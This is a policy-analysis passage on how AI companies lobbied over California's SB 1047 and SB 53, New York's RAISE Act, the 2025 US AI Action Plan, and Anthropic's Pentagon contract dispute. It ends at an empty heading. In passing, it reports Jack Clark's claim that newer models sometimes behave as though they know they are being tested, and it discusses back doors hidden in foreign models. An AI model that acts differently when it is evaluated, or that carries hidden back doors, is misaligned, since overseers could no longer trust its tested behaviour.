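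Some of the bill's opponents exaggerated its effects. The start-up incubator Y Combinator circulated a letter, signed by more than 130 founders, that said developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". The clause made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing, and Wiener removed the criminal penalty in August. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would weaken America's technological lead, and rejected his description of the firm as fearmongers. Wiener, a supporter of regulation, had made that charge a year before the White House accused Anthropic of fear-mongering.

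Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about the whistleblower protections in their long letters. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, thought these protections were among the bill's best parts. He told CalMatters that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India an OpenAI model without the approval that internal safety rules required. He believed the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly.

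Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, was the most prominent AI executive to back the bill outright. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported that, two days before the Assembly vote, he posted that it was "a tough call" but that California "should probably pass" the bill. Its rules would have applied to xAI's largest models, and Musk had called for AI regulation for years, though he was also suing OpenAI at the time and may have welcomed rules for a rival. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who supported the bill, also advised xAI, according to Fortune (2024).

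### OpenAI's argument for federal rules

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Kwon supported the aim of developing frontier models safely, but he objected that weapons risks are a matter of national security, which belongs to federal agencies with the expertise and intelligence to handle it. If states competed with Washington for qualified people, he wrote, they would dilute already scarce expertise. He also thought that a patchwork of state laws would weaken the United States against China and that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California. In his view, states could deal with biased hiring software and deepfakes, and help build data centres.

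The point about expertise is reasonable, since a state attorney general does not have classified information about biological weapons. The bill partly addressed this by requiring developers to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute and by exempting them from duties that strictly conflicted with a federal contract. It also would not have applied to the extent that federal law preempted it, and Wiener told the Los Angeles Times that he would welcome a strong federal law that did so. OpenAI could therefore have supported SB 1047 as a stopgap while still preferring federal rules.

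Kwon named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. He said one would give the federal AI Safety Institute congressional backing, another would widen access to research resources, and the third would train workers. His descriptions included no duty on frontier developers, let alone the licence Altman had suggested fifteen months earlier. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). This was slightly unfair, because Kwon did object to giving enforcement to the attorney general and a state board. But he didn't explain which safety duty was wrong or how he would improve it.

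Kwon argued that California should not regulate frontier models, both because AI might help someone build a weapon and because America needed to stay ahead. No federal statute was in prospect, so in practice his position meant that OpenAI's commitments would remain voluntary.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) said that it did not support SB 1047 as it stood but would if the legislature made all the changes the company proposed. It wanted to keep what it called the "safety core", under which companies would have to publish a safety protocol, be honest about it and have a reason to make it work. The state would not decide its contents.

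Anthropic proposed liability after a catastrophe instead of detailed rules enforced in advance. A company whose inadequate protocol had materially contributed to a catastrophe should share the liability, even if a customer or criminal had partly caused it. Anthropic gave the example of a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. Courts would not blame the laptop's maker, which could hardly have stopped him, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse, and so owes more care.

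This proposal would have exposed Anthropic itself to liability, since it was building models that might cause such a catastrophe. It would also have taken much power away from the state. Liability works badly for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and a court can act only after people have died. Anthropic argued for liability because, in its view, nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own leaders had spent months drafting its safety framework, and applying the framework to a single product launch had still exposed many ambiguities.

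The legislature accepted some of the requests. It dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new regulator, and removed the criminal penalties. It also narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred, and made the quality of a company's protocol a factor in whether the company had taken reasonable care. Anthropic considered a clause on uniform pricing of computation and models irrelevant to safety, and the final text does not include it.

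Other requests failed. The bill still required cloud providers to collect information about large customers, extended whistleblower protection to contractors, and included the catch-all category of harm. Anthropic had asked for 15 days to report incidents, because it thought a shorter deadline would distract the people responding to them, but the bill kept its 72-hour limit.

On 21 August, the day of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and what it had wanted. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain. Several newspapers counted this as support. The Nation (2024) pointed out that Anthropic also belonged to TechNet, a trade group that was opposing the bill and whose members included OpenAI, Google and Meta. This membership put Anthropic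 on both sides of the campaign, although a company can disagree with its trade association.

Amodei also responded to the argument for waiting for Congress to regulate. He wrote that national-security risks might in theory be best handled federally, but he feared that Congress would not act in time. He thought serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years. OpenAI and Anthropic thus agreed that the federal government was the better regulator but disagreed about what to do without federal rules.

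### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom (2024) did not accept OpenAI's main argument. In his veto message, he rejected the view that California had no role in risks with national-security implications. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, and that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Newsom objected to the bill's scope. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought might give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that large models would face strict standards even for basic functions, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. Senator Scott Wiener's office complained that Newsom was criticising the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

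OpenAI, Google and Meta got the veto they wanted, but Newsom's veto message is poor evidence that their letters caused it. Prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, had also asked for a veto, and Newsom had his own reasons to worry about an industry so important to California.

Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047, that it overlooked small but dangerous models, also fits badly with his later decision to sign SB 53. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test, so its main duties apply even more narrowly. It changed how much the law demanded of developers of large models, but did not fix the problem he had named.

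### SB 53 clause by clause

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend a policy for frontier models. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. Wiener drew on the group's work for a bill about disclosure, and the state Senate passed an earlier version 37 to 0. The differences between the final text of SB 1047 and the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) are large:

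| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Publication | Redacted safety protocol and audit report | Safety framework, plus a report with each new model |
| Limits on release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Only those in the developer's own framework |
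| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, including contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees who work on safety risks; large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel |
| Penalties | Up to 10 per cent of the cost of training computation, then 30 per cent, where a violation causes or threatens harm; also damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

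SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum penalty for a first harmful violation would have been above $10 million. SB 53's maximum, which BillTrack50 gives as $1 million, is less than a tenth of that. But a company can be penalized under SB 53 for breaking its own published framework even if nobody gets hurt. On liability for the harm itself, Wiener summed up the new bill as "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

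SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. The theft of a frontier model, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury. SB 1047 would have required developers to report any theft that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

Much of SB 53 wrote existing practice into law. The legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of writing and publishing safety frameworks. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September and said the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did. A company can meet the duty to publish a report with each new model by including the information in the system card it would have published anyway.

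SB 53 did add some requirements. A developer may no longer make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, unless it does so reasonably and in good faith. Developers must report serious incidents, and large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the public would otherwise not hear about. A large developer must also follow its published framework, though it can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

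Anthropic argued that without such a law, competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure. That is a good argument, and also what one would expect from a company that already discloses more than some of its rivals.

SB 53 included some changes that Anthropic had requested unsuccessfully in 2024. Incident reports are due in 15 days, the whistleblower clauses exclude contractors, there is no catch-all category of harm, and the state does not prescribe what goes into a framework. This does not prove that Anthropic wrote the terms, since Newsom's experts also favoured disclosure and other companies wanted lighter rules. SB 53 also left out Anthropic's liability proposal. Amodei had warned Newsom in 2024 that, with transparency alone, companies could adopt very weak practices and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". Anthropic endorsed SB 53 even though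 it came fairly close to that arrangement.

Early in September, legislators had also removed a clause that required outside audits, according to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53*. Anthropic then endorsed the bill. In its post, it asked for more detail about tests and for regulators to have power to update the rules, but did not ask legislators to restore the audits.

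In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat a company as compliant if it had joined comparable federal or European arrangements. After Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI welcomed it as a step towards harmonisation with federal rules, and Meta called it a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz and several trade groups had objected to the state regulating frontier models at all. The law placed little burden on OpenAI and Meta, which helps explain why they accepted it.

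### Clark's essay and Sacks's accusation

On 13 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay based on a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared people thinking about AI to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark thought that people who turned on the light to look at modern AI would find a real and mysterious creature, though many were eager to insist that it was only a machine.

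He said he was optimistic about how far the technology would go and also deeply afraid. He argued that developers grow these systems more than they design them, and that newer models sometimes behave as though they know they are being tested. He also said AI was already helping to build the tools for its successors. He asked the public to tell AI companies what worried them and to press the companies for data, including on jobs. He did not ask for licences or for limits on competitors.

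David Sacks, a technology investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". He later said the essay mattered less than what he saw as Anthropic's plan to bring in AI regulation through Democratic states.

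Amodei answered in a public statement on 21 October. He stressed how much Anthropic and the administration agreed on, including much of the government's AI Action Plan, and mentioned the company's work for the Defense Department. He wrote that Anthropic preferred a national standard but had supported SB 53 because Congress had not produced one. He also defended the company's opposition to a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate had rejected 99 to 1. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and said it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm start-ups, which were among its most important customers.

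### Does the revenue threshold support the charge?

Amodei's point about the exemption is nearly right. A start-up that has never trained a model using more than 10^26 operations has no duties under SB 53 as a developer, whatever its revenue. If it has trained one but earns less than $500 million a year, it must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. It does not have to write a safety framework or summarise its risk assessments. Because the threshold is based on revenue, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product would also fall below it.

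The mid-sized challenger is the harder case, because a firm that passes $500 million in annual revenue takes on the same duties as Google. But these duties consist mostly of writing and publishing documents, and the fines are small. In his statement, Amodei put Anthropic's revenue at about $7 billion a year. At that rate the company earns $1 million in about 75 minutes, while a firm with revenue of $500 million needs about 17 and a half hours. The burden is proportionally larger for the smaller firm, but it is far too small to keep a rival out of the market.

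The claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for the states' activity is weaker still. The Los Angeles Times counted roughly 50 AI bills in California's legislature in 2024, on subjects such as jobs and deepfakes. Anthropic did not support the most ambitious of them as written, and asked legislators to drop the regulator that bill would have created. In a KQED interview about SB 53, Amodei said the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition" (KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*).

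A critic could make a better case than Sacks did by pointing out that Anthropic got a law that required little beyond what it already did, on terms close to those it had requested. Anthropic also gained a reputation as the responsible company, which gives it valuable standing with regulators. To meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, the critic would have to show that SB 53 is worse for the public than the alternative and that Anthropic deliberately brought this about. If the alternative was no law, the case looks weak. If it was SB 1047, the public arguably did lose something, but the companies that fought SB 1047 hardest deserve at least as much suspicion as Anthropic.

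### New York, Illinois and the return of the audit

New York's RAISE Act also started strict and became milder. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Clark said that month that Anthropic had taken no position on the bill, but he worried that the state could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which would endanger smaller companies. Four months later, Sacks accused Anthropic of damaging start-ups.

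Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes reduced the fines to $1 million and $3 million and removed the ban on risky releases. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which MultiState had highlighted as a difference between the two states' bills. It also created an office within its financial regulator to oversee developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

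OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the signing and repeated that they wanted a federal law. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had chosen Alex Bores, the act's sponsor in the state Assembly, as its first target when he ran for Congress. OpenAI itself did not fund the group, but a legislator considering a stricter bill would probably notice the campaign against Bores before the company's statement of support.

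Illinois's SB 315 builds on the same disclosure model but adds an audit duty, which California had dropped from SB 53. Without an audit, disclosure laws leave the developer to choose the tests, run them and report the results. An audit requirement also means somebody has to decide who is qualified to audit a frontier model and who pays them. Under SB 1047, the developer would have hired its own auditor, who would have had to follow state regulations.

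Two other California bills dealt with those questions. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and meet standards of independence. Under SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and a certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm its models caused. Private bodies could attract more technical talent than a state agency can afford. But they would depend on developers for business, and a lenient certifier could sell them legal protection.

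## Models as national-security assets in the 2025 US AI Action Plan consultation

On 6 February 2025, while state legislators were debating the harm frontier models might cause, the new Trump administration requested ideas for an AI Action Plan to sustain the country's "AI dominance", a goal the president had set by executive order two weeks earlier. The request drew more than 10,000 comments (White House, 2025), which researchers have since studied as a whole. Anthropic sent its submission on 6 March, and OpenAI and Google sent theirs a week later.

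They all used national security claims to support a list of requests, but such a claim can be true without justifying the request.

### OpenAI on DeepSeek and state laws

OpenAI began by describing the Chinese Communist Party as determined to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. Its main evidence was R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released publicly in January. OpenAI thought R1 was at best level with several American models, but took it as a sign that the American lead is "not wide and is narrowing". Outsiders could check much of this by downloading R1 and testing it.

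OpenAI's next claims were harder to check. It said the Chinese state subsidised and controlled DeepSeek, and compared the company with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. It warned that the Chinese Communist Party could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, and that Chinese law required DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand. It also said DeepSeek's models were more likely to explain how to commit identity fraud and steal intellectual property. OpenAI linked to a security assessment by Cisco, but cited no evidence that the state controlled DeepSeek.

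Some of these risks depend on how people use the model. Someone who types into DeepSeek's app sends data to the company, while a business that runs the downloaded model on its own servers doesn't have to send it anything. A back door in the model itself would be dangerous either way, so OpenAI had good reason to ask the government to check foreign models for back doors.

It also suggested security rules for data centres in friendly countries, which could ban Chinese-made equipment and models that violate privacy or create security risks. These rules could have kept a cheap competitor out of a valuable market, though they were narrower than a ban on all Chinese models.

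OpenAI also argued that state AI laws help China, because they are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. It counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year. It proposed that companies work with the Commerce Department on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", sharing what they knew about risks and new capabilities. In return, participants would get protection from liability, including pre-emption of state rules on frontier-model security. OpenAI's example of such a rule was the vetoed SB 1047.

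The Chinese threat does not justify such broad relief from state rules. DeepSeek also escapes American taxes and labour law, but that is no reason to exempt OpenAI from them. OpenAI did not show that any state rule harms security, because it gave no estimate of how much the rule would slow a developer down. The 781 state bills covered all kinds of AI, while the relief was for rules on frontier models.

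The exchange was also uneven, because the companies would have received legal protection in return for cooperation that remained optional. Officials would still have gained useful information, including from tests at federal agencies' secure sites. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that pre-emption would need an act of Congress, so the White House could not have granted it through the plan.

### Copyright as national security

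OpenAI also wanted the government to protect AI training on copyrighted works as *fair use*, the American doctrine that allows some uses without the owner's permission. It argued that Chinese developers would use whatever data they liked, and that if American companies lacked fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". This argument treated copyright as a matter of national security.

A company without fair use can still buy licences, so it would probably face higher costs and slower negotiations before it ran out of data. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, whose author disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, called the claim of immediate defeat absurd. More than 400 Hollywood stars told the White House that AI companies should negotiate licences as other industries do. OpenAI argued more convincingly that small developers could not afford to negotiate with thousands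 of copyright owners.

Stigler's question about the oil quotas also applies to OpenAI's proposal. Even if national defence requires models trained on every available book, the government could pay the authors or set a standard fee. Under OpenAI's proposal, the authors would bear the cost of the defence policy and OpenAI would save the money. OpenAI had a direct interest in the issue because the New York Times was suing it over copyright. It also asked the government to monitor "ongoing litigation" and weigh in where "pro-innovation principles" were at risk.

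Platformer accused OpenAI and Meta of using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before anyone had heard of the company. OpenAI's submission partly supports this. In it, OpenAI described its proposals as derived from its Economic Blueprint or, for copyright, as updates to it. OpenAI had first published the Blueprint a week before DeepSeek released R1.

### Anthropic's case for testing and chip controls

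Anthropic (2025) similarly wanted the government to treat powerful AI as "a critical national asset" and to keep America dominant over China. It expected systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields to arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027.

Anthropic also reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had made "concerning improvements" in supporting parts of biological weapons development, and that voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes had validated the finding. It had found that DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about biological weaponisation, even when the intent was clearly malicious. Anthropic acknowledged that R1 did not have dangerous capabilities, but it worried about what a later model with the same lax safeguards might do.

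Anthropic therefore asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, hire technical experts and develop national-security tests for powerful models, foreign or domestic. It said that if the evidence showed critical risks, developers including Anthropic should be required to test for them, though the government would first have to build the capacity to gather that evidence. Even with this condition, the request went further than that of OpenAI, which had used the same Chinese model to argue for an optional scheme.

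Anthropic wanted the US to stop sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip, which was designed to comply with earlier export limits. The H20 was worse than Nvidia's H100 for the first stage of training, but very good at generating text, and training models by reinforcement learning requires generating huge amounts of it. Anthropic also wanted stricter checks on smuggling. At the time, buyers in many countries could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a review. Anthropic asked for a lower limit and more money for enforcement.

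Lab security mattered for the same reason. A thief who copied a finished model would get the benefit of the restricted chips without smuggling any. Anthropic asked for classified channels between labs and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances, and new security standards for the computers that train and run models.

Chip controls would have hindered Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and Nvidia would have lost the sales. A testing duty would have burdened Anthropic, but less than rivals with no testing programme. Anthropic did not ask for pre-emption or a position on fair use. But authors were suing it too, so it could have benefited from the fair-use policy that OpenAI and Google were criticised for requesting.

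### What Google and Meta added

Google complained in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. It asked the federal government to pre-empt state laws affecting frontier models, and wanted copyright and privacy rules that kept public data available for training. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule sorted countries into three tiers for exports of advanced chips. Google, one of the largest American cloud providers, criticised the rule for burdening those providers. OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers but put more countries in the top one.

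Google supported government tests in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity, provided they were voluntary. It wanted other countries to accept a test by the developer's home government, so that a company could "test once, run everywhere". This would avoid duplicated work, but foreign regulators would lose the chance to check the American result.

Google also argued that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", because the original developer often cannot see how others use its model. That is fair for a downloaded model or one inside another company's product, but much less so when the developer runs the service and can monitor it. Anthropic had accepted shared liability for catastrophes in its letter on SB 1047.

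Google even used national-security arguments against other American suppliers. It warned that many "legacy technologies" in government were an unacceptable security risk, and suggested action against anticompetitive licensing and bundling. It named no company, but Microsoft is the obvious candidate.

In a submission it gave to Platformer, Meta called open models "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China". Meta feared export controls on models like Llama and argued that these controls would let DeepSeek set the world's standard. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* adds that Meta asked federal agencies to use open models wherever possible and wanted an executive order declaring that training on public data is fair use.

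The submissions from OpenAI, Google and Meta rarely used the word "safety", though safety had been a main theme of Altman's Senate testimony two years earlier. Platformer counted the word once each in OpenAI's and Google's submissions and not at all in Meta's. OpenAI actually used it at least three times, once in the name of the AI Safety Institute.

### Power stations and federal contracts

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all wanted more electricity and more government customers. Anthropic expected training a single frontier model to require about five gigawatts by 2027, and proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by that year. Google cited a projection that data-centre demand would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026.

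OpenAI asked for the most government help. It supported tax credits, loans and government purchase guarantees, and suggested a national-security waiver from environmental review. It also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industrial supplies in the national interest, to give data centres priority for turbines and transformers. Other buyers would wait longer as a result. A power shortage could slow American AI, so the national-security argument is stronger here than for copyright. It still doesn't settle whether taxpayers or the companies should pay.

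OpenAI complained that security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector. It proposed a faster route with clear criteria. One suggested criterion was that the supplier have its own AI model in the top 20 of a recognised benchmark. OpenAI would easily meet this, but a small company selling a secure product built on another developer's model would not. The criterion resembles Yandle's clue of a standard that one firm already meets, although OpenAI offered it as one option on a list.

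Anthropic wanted the administration to identify "every instance" in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to that work. This would cover most office jobs in the government. It also urged faster purchasing by the Defense Department, a customer it later fell out with over military use of Claude.

### Nvidia and the open-model developers

Nvidia used national security to argue for selling chips to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that export controls pushed Chinese customers towards Huawei, and that America would be stronger if the world's developers built on American hardware. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* argued the opposite that July. It said that China would pursue self-reliance anyway and that Huawei was struggling to produce enough chips. No Chinese chip matched the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's H20. Memory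 bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from memory, limits how fast it can run a model.

Both companies had a commercial interest in their answers, but Anthropic's included claims about production and bandwidth that outside engineers could check. The administration restricted the H20 in April, announced in July that sales could resume, and agreed in August to take 15 per cent of the revenue, which helps the Treasury but does not make the chip less useful to the Chinese military.

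OpenAI listed free availability among the dangers of DeepSeek's R1, while Meta saw DeepSeek's success as a reason for America to give away models of its own. Meta had been making this case since before R1. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) offered Llama to American national-security agencies and their contractors, days after Reuters reported that Chinese researchers linked to the military had adapted an earlier Llama model.

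Hugging Face, which runs the most widely used site for sharing models, argued in *AI Policy @🤗* (2025) that open systems help AI meet the highest standards of security. AI Alliance (2025), a coalition that supports open AI, asked the government to prefer open models in its own work and to avoid export controls on them. Openness lets outsiders look for flaws and lets an agency run a model without sending secrets to a supplier, but it also lets a hostile user remove the safeguards.

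The same dispute continued in 2026. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that Microsoft (2026) also published, argued that the test of American leadership would be a strong open ecosystem, "not … one frontier AI model". NVIDIA sells chips to people who run open models as well as to the frontier labs, so it benefits when more organisations run their own models.

Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg was again asking for policies to reduce American developers' disadvantages against Chinese rivals, including in training data. Meta had just released its open Glimmer models, which it trained using its larger, still closed Muse Spark model.

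### Requests and results

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July. In its opening statement, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national-security imperative. The plan contains over 90 federal actions, according to the law firm Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan* (2025), and none of them was a new law.

| Request | Who made it | Response in the plan | Result |
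|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-empt state laws on frontier models | OpenAI, Google | Agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding; state laws stay in force | Partly adopted |
| Protect training on copyrighted works as fair use | OpenAI, Google, Meta | No position | Absent |
| Government tests of frontier models | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | CAISI to test for national-security risks with developers' cooperation | Adopted |
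| Compulsory tests if evidence shows critical risks | Anthropic | No duty on developers | Absent |
| Check Chinese models for back doors | OpenAI | CAISI to assess adversaries' AI systems | Adopted |
| Ban Chinese AI equipment and risky models | OpenAI | Keep adversaries' technology out of American AI infrastructure; no general ban on models | Partly adopted |
| Enforce chip controls more strictly | Anthropic | More monitoring, and possible location checks on chips | Adopted |
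| Stop H20 sales to China | Anthropic | No mention of the chip | Absent |
| Promote AI exports to allies | OpenAI, Google | Commerce and State Departments to work with industry on exports | Adopted |
| Support open models | Meta | Encourage open models and leave release decisions to developers | Adopted |
| Speed up permits and expand the power supply | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Faster permits and a stronger grid, without Anthropic's 50-gigawatt target | Adopted |
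| Speed up federal purchasing of AI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Easier procurement and wider use across agencies | Adopted |
| No developer liability for customers' misuse | Google | No liability shield | Absent |

Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission, but it did not claim to have caused them. The overlap may also reflect aims the administration had already announced. In January, Trump had ordered agencies to pursue AI dominance, and on 11 February Vice President JD Vance had warned against "excessive regulation" in Paris. The companies wrote their submissions after this and repeated the administration's language. OpenAI put a line from Trump's order at the top of its submission, and Google used Vance's phrase about catching lightning in a bottle. McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (2025) observed that the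 plan mirrored many of the president's existing aims.

Better evidence of influence would be an unusual request that only one company had made and that then appeared in the plan. Anthropic's post provides only weak evidence of this kind. It describes a task the plan gives the White House budget office in almost exactly the words of Anthropic's own March submission, but the wording is Anthropic's summary, so it shows how the company read the plan and little about who drafted it.

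The companies did not get everything they wanted. OpenAI, Google and Meta all wanted protection for training on copyrighted works, but the plan did not address the subject. Trump took their side in his speech at the launch, saying that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article a model learns from. The plan also did not pre-empt state AI laws, and only proposed using funding to put pressure on states. The Senate had rejected a ban on such laws three weeks earlier. Congress returned to pre-emption with new bills in 2026.

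Anthropic was disappointed that the plan did not do more to require developers to publish their safety tests, and it criticised the H20 reversal. It had asked for more government oversight than its rivals and got the testing institute it wanted, but the plan placed no binding duty on it or them. Procurement brought more immediate results. In September, the General Services Administration, which arranges federal purchasing, announced an agreement to support the use of Llama across the government (GSA, 2025).

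### Does a race require fewer safeguards?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, criticizes the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He cites OpenAI's and Google's submissions as examples of the rhetoric behind this belief. Abiri accepts that AI raises real security problems but questions whether deregulation would solve them. He argues that it would do so only if rules seriously slow innovation, the speed gained by removing them produces a lasting lead, and that speed helps security more than losing the safeguards harms it.

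He thinks all three assumptions are false. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, so a lead may disappear soon after a country dismantles its protections. Clear rules can also help companies by reducing uncertainty. Weaker oversight would raise the risk of cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then of biological weapons, and eventually of losing control over very advanced systems. If every country reasons the same way, all of them end up less safe.

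Abiri's claim about innovation is the weakest, because he credits environmental standards with creating Tesla and BYD. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. That suggests rules need not hurt competitiveness much, but it hardly shows that they create leading companies.

Abiri's evidence on short leads can also support the case for racing. A two-week safety test would use up about a thirteenth of a six-month American lead, but nearly a quarter of a two-month lead. Abiri concludes that such a brief lead is not worth much sacrifice, while someone who wants to race will conclude that there is no time to spare. Which of them is right depends on whether being first for a few months brings a lasting advantage, for instance because the leading model helps to build its successor, and a benchmark gap cannot show whether it does.

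The strongest reply to Abiri is that although software spreads quickly, advanced chips are hard to make and governments can restrict their sale. Anthropic argued in its submission that export controls could therefore give America a "durable lead." A country with such a lead could take the time to test its models carefully. Without one, safety rules at home might only let a foreign developer who ignores such rules get ahead.

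This reply is a good argument for controlling chips and protecting models from theft. It is a much weaker argument for OpenAI's request for relief from state law, because a country that keeps its lead through hardware has more time for safeguards. To justify the relief, OpenAI would need to show that a particular rule delays AI development enough to threaten the lead. A licence that took a year to obtain might cause that much delay, but the disclosure duties in California's SB 53 almost certainly would not.

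Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) observe in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that scepticism can look unpatriotic when American politicians describe AI as a winner-takes-all contest. This can discourage people from asking how many weeks a safety test would take, because a legislator who asks may seem to be siding with China.

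## Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense

In its 2025 submission, Anthropic urged the Defense Department to buy AI faster. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was already using Anthropic's Claude models. Within a year, the department threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, and then excluded the company from military contracts as a "supply chain risk".

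### A trusted supplier with two conditions

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of Anthropic's relationship with the Department of Defense. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the department started using Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it reached an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had been the only AI firm cleared for confidential military use.

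Anthropic allowed the department to use Claude in ways ordinary customers could not, including to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. Its terms still prohibited some uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These restrictions existed only in the contract, as Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use.

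In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

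Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the department and others that relied on it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors, suppliers and partners to end all commercial activity with Anthropic.

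### What the designation did in law

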